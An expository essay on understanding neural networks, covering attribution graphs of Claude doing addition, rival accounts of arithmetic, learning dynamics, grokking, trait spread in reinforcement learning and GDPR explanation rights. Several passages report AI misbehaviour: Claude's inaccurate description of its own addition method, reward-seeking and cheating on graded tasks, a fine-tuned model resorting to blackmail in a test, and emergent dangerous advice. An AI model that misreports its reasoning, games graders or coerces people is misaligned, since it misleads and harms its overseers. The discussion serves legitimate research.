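The second step adapts the substitute to one prompt. The researchers run the prompt through the original model and keep its attention patterns, meaning how much each attention head draws on each token. They also add a correction, called an error node, wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt.

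Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effects of features on each other simple to calculate:

arrow from feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of the arrows that lead to it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Researchers then read examples of text that activate the remaining features, label the features and group similar ones by hand.

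One graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

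Unlike SHAP and LIME, an attribution graph describes steps inside the model. But it covers only one prompt, because its attention patterns and corrections come from that prompt. Another question about a state capital would need its own graph, and the researchers would have to check whether the same features appeared. Ameisen and colleagues say the field should aim for interpretable units and connections that hold for every input, and that their graphs fall short of this.

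The method also doesn't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph has a rough path and an exact path. On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

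This method doesn't require carrying. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within five of the true sum is enough to choose the right one. Like the school method, the exact path uses a memorised table of single-digit sums.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for pairs of endings. A feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from the first and one from the second. If f(1, 4) is its total input for 1 + 4, then

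f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums aren't 5. So no feature can recognise a sum of 5 in a single step, and something has to combine particular inputs first.

Experiments on Claude itself mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the exact path and left the rough one largely intact. Claude then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92. The evidence that the paths are separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the wrong answers.

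The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't mention addition. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year, because the volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A short piece of the model's logic can therefore apply in many places.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They made a graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same rough and exact paths. Claude's description is right about 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately. A model's description of its own method is therefore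 weak evidence about its logic, even when the answer is correct and the method described would work.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

The first two studies both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the accounts differ. Much of the difference is in the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron's input rises and falls with the sum in a wave of period 10, and the neuron is active only near the peaks, which are at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark would be correct to describe the neuron by its wave, and Nikankin and colleagues would also be correct to say that it follows the rule "the answer ends in 5".

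Chalmers's distinction between representational and algorithmic interpretability also removes some of the conflict. The evidence for the helix is mainly about how the models represent numbers, while the evidence for the rules and the two paths is mainly about the computation that follows.

Researchers still disagree about those steps. Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do. The graphs of Claude support a position in between. Ameisen and colleagues found rules like Nikankin's, but connected in stages rather than just pooled, and they call the result a "graph of heuristics". They see the helix as complementary, but some of Claude's features don't fit the helix, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, which simple waves can't describe. Many rival accounts can pass the usual tests, so agreement on what single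 neurons do doesn't settle which account of the overall procedure is right.

There may also be no single answer for all models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models in general represent numbers with waves, but a simple linear method can separate the numbers by these waves only with certain combinations of data, architecture, training method and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). In models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether the waves appear. Some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, read each digit as a separate token, so they must need extra steps to combine the digits.

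None of these accounts is as short as the school method, though the paths in Claude are nearly as short for two-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues went beyond single prompts for these sums and examined the weights between all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. They could interpret most of the connections because the task was so narrow. Across all text, there are weights between millions of features, including many that are never active together, and most of these connections are hard to interpret.

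### How often tracing works

Addition is an unusually clear case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall mechanism within an hour or two, although checking it takes longer.

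Some of the failures are specific to the method. An obfuscated request for malicious software produced a graph made up almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why Claude refused it. Others may be harder to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to split the relevant features into even narrower ones. A short description of the model therefore depends on how people decide which features to treat as one concept.

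The graphs also become less reliable as they span more layers. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the substitute predicted the direction of the effect fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was massive complexity, even for simple prompts.

### Orbits without gravity

People may also look for a short rule that the model never learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits. Each training sequence gave the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. The model learned to predict the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

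Newton's law of gravitation explains all these paths. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned something equivalent, Vafa and colleagues used a small set of examples to train it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If the model already organised its predictions around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well, but its predictions were poor. Using a program that searches for formulas, the researchers found that the predictions followed a nonsensical law, which changed with the data they used.

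*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which set out to explain this failure, notes that it occurred even in a model about the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models further on a few examples. A model that keeps track of the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, and tell different positions apart. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is sensible for a model that only has to predict legal moves but doesn't capture the full state of the game.

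The orbit result shows that accurate prediction isn't evidence that a model uses the rule a scientist would use, but the model may still have a short rule of its own. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each simulated planet moves in an ellipse. Kepler predicted such orbits before anyone had a law of gravity, and a model with a rule like his would predict the paths well without representing forces.

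Their experiment also measures how the model behaves after further training, not its internal steps. They chose this approach because large models are hard to interpret from the inside and an internal account may not predict behaviour on new data. The changing force laws support their conclusion that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics, but finding out what those heuristics are would require looking inside the model.

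### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers should expect such results. They describe language models as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting from the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, study pressure and fronts rather than individual air molecules.

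Their main argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

The argument is persuasive for a whole model, because much of what a language model stores is separate facts, and no paragraph could contain them all. It is weaker for a single ability, because training can produce a network much larger than its logic. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has 512 neurons, yet its procedure fits on one line. An explanation can also be longer than a paragraph. Chemists understand chemistry even though nobody keeps all of it in mind at once. The point about unusual cases seems harder to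 answer, because a description of addition that covers most sums won't predict the 2% that Llama3.1-8B gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past failures. In one 2021 study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of texts. Google DeepMind spent months studying a circuit in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and its explanation worked less well after a slight change in the format of the task. In March 2025, DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations, because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Some of Hendrycks and Hiscott's other examples, such as saliency maps, explain single predictions, so their failures are weak evidence about the study of mechanisms.

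Hendrycks and Hiscott would start instead from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find a pattern that correlates with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. They can do this without knowing the steps that produce the pattern.

### What partial accounts can do

Defenders of mechanistic work reply that an account can be useful long before it is complete. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. OpenAI researchers used their bracket circuit to correctly predict a kind of mistake before anyone had tested for it.

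Partial accounts can also show where to intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favour saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and things that suppress this response. By changing these features, the researchers could make Claude answer a question it lacked the information for, or decline one it could have answered. This explains how a model can invent facts when a familiar name switches off the refusal but the model doesn't have the information.

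These examples contradict the claim that the work has produced almost no useful results, but they don't show that partial knowledge is enough to call a model safe. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss a dangerous computation, so finding none would be only slight evidence that none exists. The exercise with the planted flaw was also easier in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find.

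### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Researchers disagree about how fully they should try to understand these models. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations, including an ambitious one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding and a pragmatic one that focuses on safety problems. Pragmatic researchers pick a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and judge a method by whether it helps with that task.

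Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, has defended the ambitious programme. Anthropic's interpretability team shares much of that programme's aim, since it wants descriptions that hold for every input. Neel Nanda, who led the study of the transformer that adds modulo 113, has become a leading advocate of the pragmatic programme at Google DeepMind. Hendrycks and Hiscott are closer to the pragmatic side, though they reject work on circuits more firmly than many pragmatists do.

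In April 2025, Amodei expected an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He expected to reach this practical goal through detailed knowledge of features and circuits. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more.

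An advantage of the pragmatic programme is that researchers can quickly see when a method fails, as they did when sparse autoencoders failed to beat the baseline. But a tool can detect harmful requests very well without revealing how the model turns inputs into outputs. Only something like the ambitious programme would explain that, and such an explanation may be possible only for some abilities.

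### Large models in late 2026

No one has stated the logic of a whole large language model. The detailed accounts cover particular abilities, and many are of models that are now old or small. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods suit the most serious failures, such as a model that deceives its developers. 2027 is only weeks away, and these methods are still far from reliably detecting most problems.

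The amount of human labour required is one obstacle. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand when Amodei wrote, and he expected a model to contain millions. AI systems can do some of this work. They already describe what features respond to, and the 2026 survey treats automated interpretability, including AI agents that carry out investigations, as a separate orientation. The survey also discusses how to govern such agents and combine their analysis with human work.

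Agents could make far more proposals than people can, but someone still has to check which are true. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, human labels for features were generally more reliable than automatic ones, but people made mistakes too. Working from examples of text, they mislabeled the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They noticed the error only because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums. For a feature that seems to respond to harmful requests, neither a person nor an agent has a complete list of cases to check.

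Another of the survey's approaches is to have models interpret themselves, and the survey proposes ways to validate their reports. Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1 is a good reason to validate them. An agent that investigates another model has an advantage because it can change that model's activations and record the result instead of relying on a plausible description.

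## What it means to understand the learning algorithm

Working out a large network's logic is slow, but researchers can also study the process that trained it. People designed that process and can write it in full in a few lines of code. But the same kind of update rule can train a loan-scoring model or a language model. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

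Understanding a learning algorithm can mean knowing its update rule, which changes the weights at each step. It can also mean knowing what solution the rule reaches from particular data and starting weights, or why that solution works on data not used in training. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is mostly about the solution the rule reaches. For most neural networks, people fully know only the update rule.

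### Linear regression

Linear regression fits a weighted sum to data by minimising the squared error, and people understand it in all three ways. Suppose there is a single weight w, no bias, and two training examples: an input of 1 with an output of 2, and an input of 2 with an output of 3. No weight fits both exactly. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope is 2.5w − 4, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives the update rule

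new w = w − 0.1 × (2.5w − 4) = 0.75w + 0.4

The weight starts at zero and moves to 0.4, 0.7 and then 0.925. Each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the solution, 1.6. Dividing the sum of the products of input and output (8) by the sum of the squared inputs (5) gives the same answer without any training.

How well such a solution works on new data depends on where the data came from. If the true outputs are a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, then fitting d weights to n examples adds an average of

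σ²d / n

to the squared error on new outputs for the same inputs, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Doubling the number of examples halves this extra error. If the true relationship is a curve, the guarantee fails, although the update rule and the formula for the solution stay the same.

When a model has more weights than training examples, as large networks often do, the solution also depends on the starting weights. Suppose there are two inputs and one training example, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent always moves both weights by the same amount here, so it reaches 1 and 1 if it starts from 0 and 0, but 1.5 and 0.5 if it starts from 1 and 0. For a new case in which the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the two solutions predict 1 and 1.5. The training data alone doesn't determine which prediction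 is better.

### Why strong patterns come first

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions. It can compute only what a single weighted sum can, but it learns differently from one because its output depends on products of weights. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx.

Let u be the product ab, and let s be the value that fits the data. If gradient descent takes very small steps, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight and to the remaining error:

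da/dt = b(s − u)/τ

db/dt = a(s − u)/τ

Here τ is a time scale, which is longer if the learning rate is lower. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product grows as

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ

Growth is slow at first, because each small weight holds back the other. It is fastest halfway to s and then slows down again.

Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that a deep linear network with many inputs and outputs can learn separate patterns, each following an equation like this one. A pattern is a combination of inputs that tends to go with a combination of outputs, and s is its strength in the data. (The patterns and strengths are the singular vectors and singular values of the input-output correlations.) If a network is learning the properties of living things, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants and a weaker one birds from fish.

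The time until a pattern is half learned is

t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1)

where u₀ is the starting value of u. From a start of 0.001, a pattern with a strength of 4 is half learned after about 1.04τ, and one with a strength of 1 after about 3.45τ. At 1.04τ, the weaker pattern has reached less than 1% of its final size. In ordinary linear regression on the same data, both patterns would be half learned at the same time, about 0.69τ after starting from zero. The extra layer therefore changes the order of learning without changing what the model can compute. A larger start weakens the effect. From 0.1, the times are about 0.46τ and 1.10τ.

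This order may help explain why networks work on new data. If noise in the training examples produces mostly weak patterns, a network will learn the signal before the noise. Simon and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. They add that more layers, noisier gradients and penalties on large weights strengthen the tendency to learn a few patterns first.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that line up with the patterns. Ordinary networks don't meet these conditions, but they also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

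### Networks that learn without changing much inside

Theorists can also keep the nonlinear functions and simplify the weights instead. For small changes in the weights, a network's output is close to

starting output + Σ (slope of the output for each weight × change in that weight)

If this approximation holds throughout training, learning becomes linear regression again, with the slopes in place of the inputs. Researchers can then calculate the solution that training reaches and accurately predict its error on new data.

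Whether it holds depends partly on how strongly the weights affect the output. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell even though the weights barely moved, because the multiplier enlarged the effect of each tiny change. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights had to grow considerably, and they clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three neurons.

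Researchers call the case where the weights barely move the lazy regime, and the other case the rich or feature-learning regime. The same division appears in very wide networks, where it depends on how quickly the final layer's scale shrinks as the network gets wider. Scaling that layer by one over the square root of the width leads to lazy training, while scaling it by one over the width lets the network learn features.

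In the lazy regime, the hidden layers respond to each input almost as they did before training. If the starting weights were random, a researcher will find few features there that training created. The theory is therefore most complete for networks whose hidden layers contain little for researchers to explain. It also tends to overestimate how many examples ordinary networks need, because it doesn't account for their ability to learn useful features.

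### How each neuron gets its frequency

Modular addition is a rare case in which researchers can explain both the procedure a nonlinear network uses and much of how training produced it. In the network that He and colleagues trained, every neuron ended up with a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase. The starting weights are random, so each neuron begins with a small amount of all 11 frequencies, and training has to remove ten of them.

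For one frequency in one neuron, let α and β be the heights of the waves in the input and output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all the weights are small, and if the neurons square their inputs,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

where p is the modulus. These equations don't include any other frequency or neuron, so each frequency grows as if it were alone. The misalignment moves towards zero, which is why the output phase ends up at twice the input phase. Better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and taller waves speed up the alignment.

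Small advantages therefore become large. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are already aligned, with output waves of height 0.02 and 0.01, each with an input wave √2 times as tall. By the time the larger output wave reaches 0.2, the smaller has reached only about 0.018, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 11.

He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal heights, the one with the smallest misalignment will very probably come to dominate. In experiments with unequal heights, starting taller also helped a frequency dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting values determine which frequency dominates.

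The equations are the same for every frequency. When the modulus is prime and the training data include every pair of numbers, no frequency is more useful than another. In a deep linear network, by contrast, some patterns are stronger in the data, and the network learns those first.

Random starts also help explain why different neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, which is necessary for the unwanted waves to cancel. The phases start out evenly spread, and He and colleagues proved that, with infinitely many neurons, they stay evenly spread after alignment.

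The proofs cover only early training, with squaring neurons, small starting weights and all possible pairs as training data. Squaring often works badly in practice, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest. Networks with ReLUs train more reliably. Each of their neurons roughly keeps its frequency, with small amounts leaking into multiples of it. The leakage falls with the square of the multiple, according to a calculation by He and colleagues.

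### Grokking

A network trained on only some of the pairs can memorise them long before it learns to add. The delayed jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the clock-face algorithm to study what happens during the delay.

Their transformer reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training pairs early, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) At different points in training, they removed the five frequencies that the finished network would use and measured the loss on the training pairs. They also measured the loss when keeping only those frequencies.

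Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, it gradually built the clock-face algorithm while still relying partly on memorised answers. Removing the frequencies did more and more damage during this phase, although the loss on new pairs hardly changed. Performance on new pairs jumped in the final phase, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorised solution.

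Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive this change. The clock-face algorithm solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so the shrinking favours it once both fit the training data. When Nanda and colleagues reduced the weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, it didn't happen. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

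He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but their stages don't match the earlier ones.

| | Nanda and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer, modulo 113 | One layer of neurons, modulo 23 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 30% | 75% |
| Frequencies during memorisation | The final frequencies play no part | One frequency per neuron starts to stand out |
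| Size of the weights after memorisation | Falls | Grows until about step 10,000, then falls |
| Sharpest fall in loss on new pairs | Last phase | Middle stage |

In He and colleagues' network, memorising already gave about 70% accuracy on the test pairs. Because the network starts by adding its two inputs, an answer it has learned for 3 + 5 also works for 5 + 3. It failed on every test pair that it hadn't seen in either order. In the middle stage, the loss still pushed the weights up while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies. In the last stage, weight decay drove nearly all the change, and accuracy rose slowly towards 100%.

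The two studies agree that the useful structure builds up gradually and that weight decay cleans it up. Differences between the studies may come from the networks or the amount of data. He and colleagues support their account of the stages with experiments rather than proof. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. They explain the timing less well than they explain why the final solution works on new pairs.

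### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think results like these will grow into a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training the way physics describes motion, with equations for average quantities and predictions that experiments can test. They cite solvable cases such as deep linear networks, along with regularities in much larger systems.

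One of these regularities concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. In a simple valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot further each time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 21 multiplies the distance by −1.1. When researchers trained three kinds of image classifier using the full training data at each step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it. It stops rising there because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists don't yet have a good explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

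Scaling laws are better known. Within a family of networks, the final loss falls as a power of computation, data and network size. No theory can reliably predict the exponents in advance, but theory has already helped engineers choose settings. By scaling the weights and learning rate correctly with width, they can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a much larger one.

Researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it, which is the obvious reason for doubt. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is fairly recent and has supplied new phenomena to explain, and that many more people now work on the problem. Major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a theory is impossible, but it isn't evidence that one is close.

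Sceptics also point out that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues accept this and expect progress towards language models to take considerable time. But they argue that a theory of one part of training can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, and the advice on learning rates supports this.

Others say researchers need a theory of data instead, since the structure a network learns comes from its examples. Simon and colleagues want both. Deep linear networks suggest they are right, because the strengths of the patterns come from the data, but the order in which the network learns them also depends on its layers.

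Some people expect AI to understand itself before humans do, which would make the effort pointless. Simon and colleagues think human experts will remain involved in the transition, and that people will need a theory they can read to oversee AI systems. The point about oversight holds even if the prediction about experts is wrong.

Finally, critics argue that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which they say is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, and think all three are necessary. They concede that learning mechanics alone can't answer important questions about what a network's parts mean. Even if learning mechanics succeeds, interpretability researchers will therefore still have to do much of the work on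 a model's logic.

### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, language models usually go through further training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model assigns them rewards, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Even when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, other traits can also become more common.

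*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers to coding problems contain long comments. These answers pass the tests 60% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share with long comments rises from 50% to 60%, even if comments have no effect on whether the code works. Dividing the covariance between long comments and reward (0.05) by the average reward (0.5) gives the same rise of 0.1.

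The paper tests this idea on a small artificial model whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait became more common when it tended to appear in good actions and rarer when it tended to appear in poor ones, even though the reward rule was the same in every run. A trait that appeared in none of the model's actions couldn't change. Which traits spread therefore depends on what the model already does as well as on the reward.

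In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, designed to measure the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and hope it will replace some of the informal arguments about why models develop harmful traits. If developers know which pressure produces such a trait, they can try to change that pressure instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

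Reward-seeking is one trait researchers might want to track. A model could get high scores by learning a separate good habit for each kind of task, or by working out each time what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to hypothesize that more varied training makes this second strategy more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

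A model's weights can also change in a surprisingly regular way during reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) split the total change in a model's weights into patterns and kept only the strongest one, which recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. Across eight models and seven training algorithms, they found that this pattern changed in an almost straight line, so they could estimate its final state from early in training. Their forecast could save much of the computation, but it doesn't explain what the new weights do.

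### Learning inside a single run

The distinction between a model and its learning algorithm seems less clear when the model itself learns. A language model that reads "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" will often continue with 6 although its weights don't change, an ability called in-context learning.

A fixed network can carry out a step of gradient descent in this way. Suppose a weight starts at zero and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the examples in the prompt. After one step with learning rate η, the prediction for a new input x is

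η × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

where each xᵢ is an example's input and yᵢ is its output. An attention head without the softmax can compute the same sum if its query is x, its keys are the xᵢ and its values are the yᵢ. For the prompt above, a learning rate of 0.2 gives 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

This proves that a network could learn this way, but language models may use other methods. Interpretability researchers have linked in-context learning to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Simon and colleagues list these heads among the discoveries that theorists have since tried to explain.

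Whatever method a model uses to learn from examples in its prompt, that method is part of the model's logic, because fixed weights carry it out. The learning algorithm is still the procedure that set those weights. A full account would have to describe how the model learns from a prompt and explain why training produced a model that can do so. Even with that account, predicting what the model will conclude from a prompt would require knowing the examples in it.

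### Asking training about one output

Training-data attribution is an attempt to find the training examples responsible for a particular output. It concerns the learning algorithm but explains only a single prediction.

| | One output | In general |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Why did it refuse this applicant? | How does it get from income and debt to a decision? |
| The learning algorithm | Which past loans led to this refusal? | Why does training on such records produce such a rule? |

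Analytical-level interpretability covers the right-hand column, so training-data attribution falls outside it, as SHAP does.

For linear regression, attribution can be exact. The two training examples above gave a weight of 1.6, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 4.8. Without the example (2, 3), the weight would be 2 and the prediction 6, so that example lowered the prediction by 1.2. Without (1, 2), the weight would be 1.5 and the prediction 4.5, so that example raised it by 0.3.

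Retraining a large network once for every example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect. If f is the network's output, one small step of gradient descent on an example x′ changes the output for x by about

−η × (slope of the loss with respect to f at x′) × Σ (slope of f at x × slope of f at x′)

where the sum runs over all the weights. Some methods add up such effects over the course of training. In the lazy regime, the slopes of the output hardly change, so the calculation is much simpler. Outside it, an example's effect depends on when the network saw it and on what it had already learned.

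Removing the examples that seem responsible for a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. The fine-tuned model sometimes got confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the answers. Having a different teacher answer small sets of the prompts removed the traits, but dropping those prompts from training did not.

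Dropping an example and replacing it are different interventions, and they can lead to different conclusions about what caused a behaviour. If many examples carry faint traces of the same trait, the trait may remain after any small group of them is dropped. Engels and Nanda discuss a hypothesis that a teacher model can pass on traits through text with no visible connection to them, if it started from the same weights as the student. They still don't know which examples, or which characteristics of those examples, let the traits survive filtering.

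### Why the learning algorithm does not reveal a model's logic

The same update rule produces different models from different data or starting weights, so knowing the rule isn't enough to understand any one model. The theory by He and colleagues explains why a neuron will settle on one frequency, but finding out which one requires looking at either the starting weights or the trained network.

Having the data and the starting weights as well as the code still isn't enough for understanding. Anyone with all three and enough computers can run the training and get the exact weights of the finished model. In linear regression, those weights are the rule the model uses to make predictions, but in a language model they are the billions of numbers that researchers were trying to understand.

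A theory of training might make the weights easier to interpret, but so far interpreting weights has helped the theory more than the reverse. Researchers found the clock-face algorithm by examining trained networks. He et al. then followed the frequencies through training because they already knew that frequencies mattered. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. Evolution explains why animals have hearts, but anatomists still had to dissect animals to learn how hearts work.

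People who know exactly how they trained a model can still be surprised by what it learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. To their surprise, the model also began to give dangerous advice and praise Hitler. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. This model cheated on graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers made another situation look like a graded task. Both groups chose the data and knew the update rule, but they had to test the finished models to find out how far the bad behaviour had spread.

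## What the law asks for: the logic involved and the reasons for one decision

In the European Union, a person can demand an explanation from a company that used a model to refuse them a loan. This right comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These words seem to describe the model's general procedure, but people usually invoke them because of one decision, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover the reasons for it.

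The right matters most for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of the reasons for a specific decision, such as how a system weighted a particular applicant's features. In their view, the GDPR covers only a system's general functionality, such as its criteria or decision trees. This distinction is close to the one between a model's logic and an explanation of a single prediction.

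They argued partly from the timing in Articles 13 and 14, which use the same phrase about the logic involved and require companies to provide this information around the time they collect the data. No decision exists at that point, so they reasoned that the phrase can only refer to how the system works in general, and that it should mean the same in Article 15. They also pointed out that Article 22 doesn't list an explanation among its safeguards. Recital 71 does mention one, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves.

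Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They thought information is meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a full enough description of the system, together with the applicant's data, also explains the applicant's result.

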